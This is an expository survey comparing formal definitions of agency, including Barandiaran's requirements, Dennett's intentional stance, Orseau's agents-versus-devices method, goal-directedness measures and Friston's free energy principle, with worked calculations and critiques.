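# Formal definitions of agency: prediction-based, causality-based and relational approaches compared

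## What a formal definition of agency has to settle, and three ways of giving one

Informally, an agent is a system that acts on its own, for a goal, in an environment (Baltieri, 2023, *A relational theory of agency (and goals?)*). Biologists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all use the word in roughly this sense. The system is the part of the world under study, and the environment is everything it interacts with. A formal definition replaces "on its own" and "for a goal" with mathematical conditions, so that someone who knew how a physical system works could calculate whether it is an agent. Researchers have proposed several conflicting definitions of this kind since the 1990s.

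All of them rely on the difference between an action and a mere happening. A bird that turns into the wind is doing something, whereas a weathervane is only turned by a gust. *Defining agency* (Baltieri, 2023) takes this distinction from the researcher Simon McGregor, with happenings defined as events that have purely mechanical causes and actions as things an agent does. But physics covers the bird's movements as fully as the vane's, so the presence of mechanical causes cannot separate actions from happenings.

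Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) argue in *Agents and Devices* that Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path directly, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground, where it always ends up, leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than the setting. This can be described as an if-then rule or as a goal of keeping the room near the setting, and neither description is much simpler than the other. A bacterium swims towards food by changing how its flagella, the threads that propel it, rotate. A chemist can describe each step without mentioning goals, but the food keeps the bacterium alive, whereas a warm room does not keep the thermostat running.

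Many people would call a bacterium an agent, but not a stone, and would hesitate over a thermostat. The informal idea that an agent acts and has goals doesn't justify these verdicts, because whether these things act or have goals is what is in doubt. Goals are especially easy to attribute. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that a broken thermostat which always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees", and that a rock on a slope fits the goal of rolling down it. The paper also cites a result from inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods for inferring what reward a system pursues from its behaviour. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good.

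### The three requirements of 2009

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) reviews eight definitions of agency from robotics, artificial intelligence and theoretical biology. Most of them rely on words such as "perceive", "act" and "goal", which need defining as much as "agent" does. In their textbook, for example, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The paper extracts what the definitions share and turns it into three requirements, each necessary for agency and together sufficient.

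Individuality is the requirement that the system set itself apart from its surroundings. An observer can group any objects together. For example, a table, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace", but only for the person who works there. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

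Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity and does not merely undergo what the environment does to it. Barandiaran and colleagues tried two ways of measuring this and found both wanting. One is energy: a cell that pumps ions spends its own, and a cell that bursts by osmosis does not. But a gliding bird travels on the wind's energy and steers with slight movements of its wings, and gliding still looks like something the bird does. The other is statistics: look for changes inside the system that regularly precede changes outside it. Yet someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move almost identically, apart from a split second at the edge. They settled on a weaker notion, modulation, and wrote it as follows, with S for the state of the agent and E for that of the environment:

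dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

The equations for the agent (S) and the environment (E) are symmetrical, since each changes at a rate that depends on both. Q stands for the conditions under which the two interact, and p for some of those conditions. The agent can alter p during some interval T and the environment typically does not, which makes their relation asymmetrical. For example, the diver's leg muscles push the diver off solid ground into free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

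Normativity is the requirement that the system regulate its activity by a norm of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet. A bacterium can fail to find food, and that is bad for the bacterium whatever an observer thinks, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The requirement is needed to exclude cases such as the tremors of Parkinson's disease, where the patient is an individual and the source of the movement but does not regulate it by any norm. Barandiaran and colleagues applied the requirements to five cases.

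| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming by chemical signals to sustain its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

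Their full definition describes a kind of organisation that would meet all three. The system is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, and in which any process would run down if isolated. The system also changes the conditions of its exchange with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. Living things that need to regulate their exchanges qualify. Other things might too, because the processes need not be chemical and could be habits or patterns of brain activity. A system that only optimises a function fixed from outside does not qualify, which appears to exclude a thermostat set by the householder.

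This is not yet a formula. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that a modeller is often free to choose what to treat as a condition p and what as an ordinary variable, and the asymmetry depends on that choice. Ideally, they say, one could apply a definition almost automatically to a model with unlabelled variables and find the system's boundary, its norms and whether it is an agent. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026), McGregor objected in 2016 that the three requirements are phenomenological and hard to put into mathematics. Abel and colleagues accept them as a starting point but divide them into four by separating having a goal from adapting towards it. They argue that a verdict on any of the four depends on a prior choice by whoever is judging. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) still grounds agency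 in self-maintaining systems. Even without a full formalisation, the requirements give three questions to ask of any theory: how it draws the system's boundary, what makes the system the source of its activity, and where the norm comes from.

### States, information and interventions

The theories share a few mathematical concepts. *A history of studies of agency* (Baltieri, 2023) defines a discrete deterministic dynamical system as a pair (X, α), where X is a set of states and the update rule α: X → X gives the next state for each present one. For a simple traffic light, the rule takes red to green, green to amber and amber to red. In a Markov chain, the present state determines only the probabilities of the next one, and earlier states add no information. If rain follows a wet day with probability 0.7 and a dry day with probability 0.2, a forecaster who knows today's weather can ignore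 yesterday's.

Mutual information measures how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. A fair coin toss and an accurate report of it share 1 bit, while two separate tosses share none. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the information X and Y share once Z is known. It can be smaller than I(X; Y). Two thermometers in one room agree closely, but someone who already knows the exact temperature learns almost nothing more about one reading from the other. It can also be larger. If a lamp lights exactly when two fair coins land differently, the tosses share 0 bits, but anyone who can see the lamp can work out one toss from the other, so the conditional value is 1 bit.

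None of these quantities shows what causes what when it is calculated from records alone. A falling barometer and a coming storm share information because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the barometer's needle down by hand does not bring a storm. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside and seeing what follows, while reading the dial is only observation. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions to find the arrows of a causal graph. The test for an arrow from one variable to another is to intervene on the first, hold all variables except these two fixed, and check whether the second responds.

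### Dennett's stances

Several of the theories also draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one works out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one follows the program and assumes that nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, one ascribes to the machine goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and information about the board, and predicts the most rational move. The last two stances are shortcuts, and their predictions can fail. A breakdown can spoil a prediction from the design stance, and a weakness in the program can spoil one from the intentional stance even when the program runs perfectly. But Dennett thought only the intentional stance was practical for the best chess computers of 1971.

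In that paper, a thing is an intentional system only relative to someone's strategy for predicting it, and Dennett leaves aside whether the computer really has beliefs. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) makes the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, no further fact separates real believers from as-if agents, systems whose behaviour merely fits a description in terms of goals and beliefs.

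The obvious objection is that everything would count as an agent. Dennett raises it himself, using the lectern he is speaking from as an example. If we suppose that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will not move. He answers that the prediction is worthless because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs to match.

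Dennett credits another objection to Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians were so good at physics that they could predict every human movement particle by particle. They wouldn't need the intentional stance, so to them humans would seem to be no more believers than thermostats are. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with any of countless finger movements and vocal vibrations, and the market responds the same way to all of them. He says that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective".

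The two answers are hard to reconcile. The lectern fails because the intentional stance adds nothing to what the predictor already knew, but by that test humans also fail when the predictor is a Martian. Humans still qualify because of a pattern that exists for any predictor, but Dennett gives no measure of how much pattern is enough. A mathematical version needs such a measure, and it must specify what the intentional description is compared with. Orseau and colleagues built a version that leaves out the design stance and compares only the physical and the intentional.

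### Baltieri's three families

The division of the theories into three families comes from Baltieri (2023), *First-principles definitions of agents*, a lecture given on 9 February 2023. Each family has a slogan and three examples.

| Family | Slogan | Theories |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-based | "Agency in the eye of the beholder" | Free energy principle; informational individual; behavioural compression |
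| Causality-based | "Agency as a property intrinsic to a system" | Integrated information theory; semantic information; mechanised causal graphs |
| Relational | "Agency with respect to something" | Dynamical systems for agent-environment interactions; Bayesian interpretation map; categorical agent-environment interactions |

Prediction-based theories derive from Dennett's view that a system is an agent if treating it as one helps to predict what it does. Baltieri calls the proposal of Orseau and colleagues "behavioural compression". Causality-based theories start from the idea that actions are causes. Baltieri traces them to Donald Davidson, who held that mental states cause actions, and to Judea Pearl's mathematics of intervention. Relational theories define agency by how a system relates to its environment, to an observer or to other systems. They have roots in cybernetics, the mid-century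 study of control and feedback, and in the work of Randall Beer. The last relational theory was Baltieri's own unfinished project. He had renamed it the "synthetic internal model principle" by 12 March 2023, when he presented the same three families in the talk that also asked whether a glider in the Game of Life is an agent.

He raised doubts about each family of definitions. Prediction-based methods cannot tell a real agent from an as-if agent. Somebody has to choose the variables in causality-based methods, so although these methods look independent of the observer, he calls that independence "not really clear" on one of his slides. Relational methods may be so general that they pick out something other than agency.

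This scheme comes from a set of teaching slides and has no firmer basis. Baltieri warned in them that the frameworks have various aims, including defining individuality and autonomy, and that he would read them all as accounts of agency. Integrated information theory began as a theory of consciousness, and the informational individual belongs to a theory of individuality. If such a theory gives an odd result for a thermostat, that may count against using it to define agency without counting against the theory in its own field.

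Others have grouped these approaches differently. *Hybrid Life*, an earlier review of work in artificial life by Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues (2022), covers much of the same ground but does not use the three families or include behavioural compression or mechanised causal graphs. It presents semantic information as an extension of the work on informational individuals, with a causal condition added, whereas the slides put the two in different families. Ohmura and colleagues divide theories into those that model an agent from outside and those that explain how an action starts. They put Kenton's causal graphs and the interpretation maps of Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo in the first group, treating both as developments of the intentional stance. Kenton and colleagues partly agree, since *Discovering Agents* presents its causal account as either an alternative to the intentional stance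 or an elaboration of it, depending on how one interprets the stance.

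## Agents as systems best predicted by a goal

Orseau and colleagues add a measure to Dennett's account, so that the choice between the physical and the intentional stance becomes a calculation. An observer records a system's trajectory, which consists of its input x and output y at each time step, and compares two ways of predicting the outputs. A "device" is a rule that goes straight from what has happened so far to the next output. An "agent" chooses its outputs because they serve a goal. The better the agents predict the trajectory relative to the devices, the more likely the system is to be an agent.

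### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

The observer does not know beforehand which device or which agent to test, so each side of the comparison is a mixture, a weighted average of many predictions. For devices it is

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

Here d(y | x) is the probability that device d assigns to the recorded outputs, and w_d is the weight the observer gave that device in advance. The weights add up to 1, so a mixture that covers many devices can give only a little weight to each. Without this restriction the comparison would be worthless, because an observer who allows for every possible device always has one that fits.

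An agent needs a goal and a model of its environment. The goal is a utility function u, which gives each moment of the trajectory a value between 0 and 1. The model gives the probability of each possible next input. Together they determine the best action at every step, the one with the highest expected total of present and (discounted) future utility. Since real agents make mistakes, Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and they average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If there are A possible actions and exactly one is best at each step, an agent with goal u gives a trajectory of T steps the probability

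π_u(y | x) = 1 / [(A − 1)^(T − k) · (T + 1) · C(T, k)]

where k is the number of steps at which the system took the best action and C(T, k) is the number of ways of choosing k steps out of T. The agent mixture M_g is the weighted average of this quantity over all the goals the observer considers.

Before seeing anything, the observer gives devices and agents a probability of ½ each. Bayes' rule then reduces to

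P(agent | trajectory) = M_g(y | x) / [M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x)]

Orseau and colleagues call this probability subjective, because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases as well as on the system.

### When the devices include every program

The most inclusive choice is to count every computable rule as a device. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction gives an ℓ-bit program the weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. If some ℓ-bit program describes the system well, the weighted mixture soon predicts almost as well as that program, and its total disadvantage never exceeds ℓ bits.

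But then the devices include the agents. One of the programs is an interpreter that reads the description of a goal and works out the best action. Together, the interpreter and a goal form a rule from inputs to outputs, which is a device. If the interpreter is c bits long, every agent reappears among the devices with at least 2^−c of its original weight, so M_d is at least 2^−c · M_g. The odds in favour of agency therefore cannot exceed 2^c to 1, however long and purposeful the trajectory. If c were 10, the probability of agency could never exceed about 0.999. A real planning program would be much longer, but its length depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in planning command, the odds could hardly rise above even.

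The speed prior, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2002, also penalises programs for the time they take to run. Planning is slow, so describing an agent as a device incurs a large penalty. This creates the opposite problem, because the agent mixture is not penalised for the time its planning takes. If every device can also be written as an agent with a suitable goal, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by cutting the weight of a goal from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. They offer this only as an example, and the theory does not determine how large the correction should be.

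### The grid-world experiments

The experiments used neither of these priors. A triangle moves up, down, left or right in a walled grid that contains a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. A device's move depends only on the kind of cell in front of it (wall, empty or one of the four balloons) and its own last move. Assigning one of four moves to each of these 24 contexts gives 4^24 deterministic devices, on the order of 10^14. The mixture also includes devices that sometimes depart from their rule. An agent knows the whole map and wants to reach one of the four balloons.

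The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigned to the trajectory, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Trajectory | Devices | Agents | Probability of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Near 0 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Reaching the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Near 1 |
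| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.09 | 45.55 | Near 0 |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Near 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still counted as agent-like because the blue balloon is hard to reach and simple reactions rarely lead there. The wall-following run is less informative than it looks, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals and so was never compared with a simple reactive rule. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but that such a rule makes this unnecessary.

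In the switching run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards the green one. Modelling it as an agent with a single fixed goal predicted this path worse than modelling it as a device (92.14 against 64.49, where lower is better), so it would have counted as a device. Orseau and colleagues then let agents change goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, and with the same trajectory the triangle counted as an agent.

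The random run shows a different weakness, which is that the method can only divide probability between two descriptions, even when neither fits. Guessing each of the 100 moves with probability ¼ would score 138.6, better than either mixture, yet the method gives "device" a probability of 0.92. Baltieri lists incompressible behaviour as an open problem for the approach.

### How the list of goals changes the answer

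A short calculation shows how much depends on the observer's choices. Suppose the triangle moves right ten times along an open corridor, always in the same context, and each move is the only best one for a single goal at the far end. With four possible actions, the formula for the device mixture gives

M_d = 3! · 10! / 13! = 1/286 ≈ 0.0035

The device mixture initially assigns equal probability to every move, so the first move right has a probability of 1/4. The probability rises to 2/5 for the second move right, 3/6 for the third, and so on up to 10/13 for the tenth. The product of these fractions is 1/286.

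For the agent whose goal is at the end of the corridor, all ten moves are best, so T and k are both 10 and the formula gives 1/11. If the observer considers N goals and weights them equally, this agent contributes 1/(11N). A goal for which none of the moves was best would contribute only about 0.0000015 before weighting, so one can ignore it. Therefore

P(agent) = (1/(11N)) / (1/(11N) + 1/286) = 26 / (26 + N)

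The probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.87 with 4 goals, exactly ½ with 26, and 0.21 with 100, even though the triangle behaves the same way each time. The probability depends on the share of goals that fit this behaviour, so if 25 of the 100 goals lay straight ahead, it would be 0.87 again.

More observed moves can make up for a long list of goals. After T moves to the right, the odds for agency are (T + 2)(T + 3) to 6N, so with 100 goals they are even after 22 moves and keep rising. But a ball rolling down the corridor towards one of the listed goals would also come to look like an agent, because the device mixture has a separate unknown probability for each direction, while the agent mixture has only an unknown error rate. If the observer gave a tenth of the device weight to the rule "always move right", the probability of agency after ten moves with 4 goals would fall from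 0.87 to about 0.18.

Baltieri's slides leave it unclear whether different goals and predictors would change the results, but in this example they do. An observer who lists the goals after watching the system can make almost anything look like an agent, so the observer has to list them beforehand and keep the ones that turn out not to fit. The list of devices has to meet the same conditions.

### Measuring goal-directedness against chance

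MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett but drop the devices. They ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

The policy π is what the system actually does, D is a decision, Pa_D is what D directly depends on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The policy π′ is a prediction derived from the utility function U. For each achievable level of success at U, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it, so the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. MEG uses the one that predicts best.

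"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of this prediction is 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because reliable avoidance is equally unlikely to be an accident. Doubling the utilities doesn't change any of these scores.

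MEG compares the goal only with chance, so a high score rules out luck as an explanation but not a simple mechanical rule. Orseau and colleagues' method also compares the goal with mechanical rules. MEG's advantages are that it gives a degree of goal-directedness and needs no list of devices.

If the goal is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions and take the highest score. The class must be limited, because otherwise every deterministic policy would count as perfectly directed at the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over variables other than actions, such as positions in a grid. They mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative.

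Their tests used CliffWorld, a windy 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top edge. They calculated the best policy for a goal region of one, two, three and four squares. Measured against the true goal, the scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, mostly falling as the goal became easier to reach. When the program had to search for a goal, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted it very well. For the larger regions, the search therefore found a goal that predicted the policy well but was not the one that produced it.

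Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object in general to this kind of measurement. In one of their examples, the maze contains no cheese, so random wandering is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. MEG gives every policy a score of 0, since the mouse cannot affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviour equally directed at cheese. This reply seems weak, because a score of 0 means only that there is no evidence of a goal. Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour is consistent with all three goals. The CliffWorld result is an example of the same problem.

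Another difficulty is that a clumsy agent scores low however hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a system's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return its abilities allow − random return)

A system that builds a 17 cm tower has a goal-directedness (GD) of 2/3 if picking blocks at random would give 15 cm and full use of its measuring skill would give 18 cm. Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models in the spring of 2025 and found that most did not fully use their abilities. The models often measured a block carefully when that was the whole task but carelessly when it was one step in building a tower. Because the goal is given in the instructions, GD measures how fully a system pursues that goal and does not establish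 whether the system is an agent.

### Agents and lookalikes

The grid-world experiments illustrate Baltieri's objection that prediction cannot tell real agents from as-if agents. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves, so the triangle had no goal when it went to the magenta balloon, yet the calculation gave it a probability of agency of 0.999. Even if the calculation detected the experimenters' goal, it did not establish whether the triangle is an agent, because a trajectory does not show where the goal is located.

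Followers of Dennett have two replies. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats talk of agency as a way of compressing behaviour, which scientists choose for its predictive power. On that view, there is no hidden property for the method to miss. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues more cautiously that the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. Because evidence can mislead, this argument allows that some systems may only look like agents. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that if agency is a matter of useful description, a measurement of it describes how well a model fits a system and cannot be taken to reveal an objective property of the system alone. This conclusion fits Hallgren's view better than the more cautious one.

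A theorem in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) makes both replies harder to apply. It states that for every deterministic behaviour, some combination of goal and believed environment makes that behaviour the only optimal one. The proof uses an environment in which a single departure from the behaviour makes success impossible. A wall-following triangle is then perfectly rational if it is taken to believe that it will fail unless it follows walls. McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to Orseau's approach, and their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether one can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way even in principle.

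The theorem shows that fitting some goal is no evidence of agency. It does not refute a method that fixes its goals beforehand or penalises complicated ones, because a goal that spells out the whole behaviour would then be heavily penalised. But the verdict depends entirely on those penalties, which the observer chooses. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet determine which of the many possible goals and beliefs describes a system better. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's dynamics are consistent with an interpretation as a rational agent, instead of comparing predictions.

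Looking inside the system might help. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through grids to a goal square. They trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58% on average were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. However, across grid sizes, 82.5% of all moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid and about 87% on the real one, so the model's supposed beliefs predicted its behaviour slightly worse than the facts did. Altering the activity in a single layer also did not change the moves. Rajcic and Søgaard had less success with a cruder method. They trained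 up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given their raw weights could not identify which task each had learned.

An agent and a lookalike could also behave differently in new circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical system that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each works in ordinary patients. The paper constructs two internal models that agree on everything an observer could have seen so far. Then a second drug brings every patient's blood pressure to the same level. Under one model, the treatments now succeed with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and under the other with 0.8 and 0.4, so the system's choice depends on which model it has. The observer could not have learned which from any record of its past choices. Bellot and colleagues assume from the start that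 the system is an agent with a model of the world, so their result concerns which agent it is. It also limits what a good score on past behaviour can establish about any system. MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG has this limitation and suggest intervening on the system's surroundings to see which goals still predict what it does.

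## The free energy principle: agents as parts that appear to infer their surroundings

Orseau and colleagues' method requires an observer to list possible goals before watching a system. The neuroscientist Karl Friston tried to do without such a list. His free energy principle, which Baltieri places in the prediction-based family, starts from the physics of a system and its environment together. It concludes that any part with the right kind of boundary will look as if it infers what lies beyond the boundary and acts accordingly. The principle does not claim that the part actually makes inferences.

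Friston had earlier argued that living things must minimise free energy because otherwise they would disperse and cease to exist. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) admits that this argument is somewhat tautological and reverses it, arguing that anything that exists and has a boundary will appear to minimise free energy.

### From a steady state to a belief

The argument begins with one large state x, which covers the system and its environment and changes by a fixed rule plus random noise ω:

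dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Friston assumes that the process is ergodic, so that in the long run the share of time it spends in each region of states settles to a fixed value. These shares form the steady-state density p(x). For living things this must be a nonequilibrium steady state, which lasts only as long as energy keeps flowing in. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) takes its existence as an axiom. One can then write the rule in terms of the density:

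f(x) = (Γ + R) ∇ ln p(x)

Γ is the strength of the noise, and its term pushes the state towards more probable regions, which offsets the noise's scattering. The term with R moves the state along lines of equal probability. If a single variable has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the gradient of ln p is −x, so the rule pulls the variable back towards 0, more strongly the further away it is.

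Next, Friston divides x into external states e, sensory states s, active states a and internal states i. External and internal states affect each other only through the sensory and active states. In a cell, the membrane provides the sensory states, and the protein filaments beneath it provide the active states. Together, the sensory and active states form the blanket, b. It is a Markov blanket if, once b is known, the internal and external states are statistically independent:

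p(e, i | b) = p(e | b) p(i | b)

Friston thinks such blankets are almost inevitable wherever forces are short-range, because distant things can then affect each other only through what lies between them.

The blanket lets us pair internal states with external ones. In Friston's later paper *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), each blanket state has an average internal state and a distribution of external states. If no two blanket states share the same average internal state, that average determines the distribution, and one can read the average as a belief about the outside.

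Variational free energy measures how well a belief q(e) fits:

F(q, b) = −ln p(b) + KL(q(e) ‖ p(e | b))

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(e) ln [q(e) / p(e)] de

The term −ln p(b) is the surprise of the blanket state, which is higher for rarer states. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the belief equals the true distribution of external states given the blanket, and positive otherwise. F is therefore never lower than the surprise. Changing the belief can lower only the divergence, but acting can also lower the surprise by bringing about a more common blanket state. Statisticians use F because they can calculate it without calculating p(b), which would require summing over every possible external state (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). Despite the name "free energy", F is not a physical energy (*Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics*, 2025).

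Friston concludes that internal and active states change in the direction that lowers F. The internal states then appear to infer the external ones, and the active states appear to keep the system in its usual condition. He adds that this agrees with the good regulator theorem, according to which every good regulator is a model of its environment.

### A case with three variables

Suppose that e, b and i are single variables, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between e and b is 0.8, and the correlation between i and b is 0.5. For such variables, b is a Markov blanket exactly when the entry for e and i in the inverse of the covariance matrix is 0. Here that requires a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 between e and i, so that everything they share passes through b. The averages for a given blanket state are

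average of i = 0.5b
average of e = 0.8b, with variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36

An average internal state m therefore corresponds to the belief that e lies around 1.6m, with variance 0.36. When b is 1, m is 0.5 and the belief centres on 0.8, which is correct. The free energy of a belief of this form is

F = −ln p(b) + (1.6m − 0.8b)² / 0.72

With b at 1, F is 2.31 for m = 0, 1.64 for m = 0.25 and 1.42 for m = 0.5, where it equals the surprise. If the average internal state moves from 0 to 0.5 after the blanket changes from 0 to 1, the free energy falls, as if an observer were correcting a mistaken belief.

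The match holds only for the average. When b is 1, the internal state has a standard deviation of about 0.87, so a belief read from its actual value would typically be off by about 1.4, more than the standard deviation of e.

The map also exists without a Markov blanket, as *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) points out for linear systems in general. If the correlation between e and i were 0.6, b would no longer be a blanket, but both averages and the factor of 1.6 would stay the same. The blanket ensures that someone who knew b could not improve the belief by also looking at i.

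### What counts as an agent

On this account, an agent consists of internal states and their blanket. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston calls this combination a particle and describes its active and internal states as autonomous because external states do not influence them. The theory addresses each of the three requirements of 2009. The blanket separates the individual from its surroundings, the active states make it a source of activity, and the steady state provides a norm, since a system does well when it stays in its usual states. But this norm is weak, because anything that persists meets it. In a set of slides, Baltieri summarises the theory as a claim about every "thing" and asks whether quantum systems would count as agents too.

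Agents can contain other agents, because a blanket is a relation between sets of variables and one can divide the same variables in more than one way. A cell's blanket is its membrane, and the body containing it has its own blanket. Baltieri and colleagues see it as a strength that cells, people and societies can all be agents at once, but they warn that without further constraints everything might count as an agent.

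One such constraint concerns the future. According to *The Markov blankets of life*, active inference, the theory of action built on the principle, assumes that organisms choose actions that minimise expected free energy. In Levine's version, a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) has the score

G(π) = Σ E[−ln g(s_t)] − Σ I(e_t; s_t)

where g is a distribution that gives high probability to the sensory states the agent prefers, and the sums run over future times t. The first term penalises unwelcome sensations. The second rewards observations that carry information about the hidden external state.

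Suppose g gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1. An action certain to lead to cold scores 2.30, and one certain to lead to warmth scores 0.11, where lower is better. Entering an unknown cave that is equally likely to be warm or cold scores 1.20 − 0.69 = 0.51, where the 0.69 is subtracted because one visit reveals which it is. A creature with no sure way to get warm would therefore explore the cave. Levine notes that without g and the information term, a creature that minimised surprise would look for a dark, quiet room and stay there.

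Expected free energy separates planning creatures from stones, but it is an added assumption that does not follow from having a Markov blanket. It also brings back the problem of choosing goals, since ln g works like a utility function.

### Two meanings of "Markov blanket"

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a feature of statistical models. In a causal graph without loops, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. A statistician who knows the values of these variables can ignore the rest of the graph when estimating the variable.

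*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega, Baltieri and colleagues, distinguishes these "Pearl blankets", which are part of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between a system and the world. A scientist who uses a Pearl blanket infers something with a model, whereas Friston claims that the system itself performs inference and is a model of its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics supports only the use of Pearl blankets. Anyone who wants blankets to settle where a mind or an organism ends must add metaphysical premises, and the answer then depends on those premises.

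Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that drawing conclusions about the world from a modelling tool is dangerous. But they object to a sharp division between blankets in a model and boundaries in the world, and propose a continuum of readings instead. That may describe scientific practice better, but it doesn't provide the rule that a definition of agency needs for deciding when a blanket in a model represents a boundary in the world.

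### Gaps in the derivation

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that Friston and his colleagues had used "Markov blanket" for two different conditions. The 2013 condition was that internal and external states do not influence each other directly. Later papers required these states to be independent in the steady-state density, given the state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues showed by example that either condition can hold without the other. Internal and external states that do not influence each other directly can still be correlated given the blanket's present state, because the effects of earlier exchanges persist in both.

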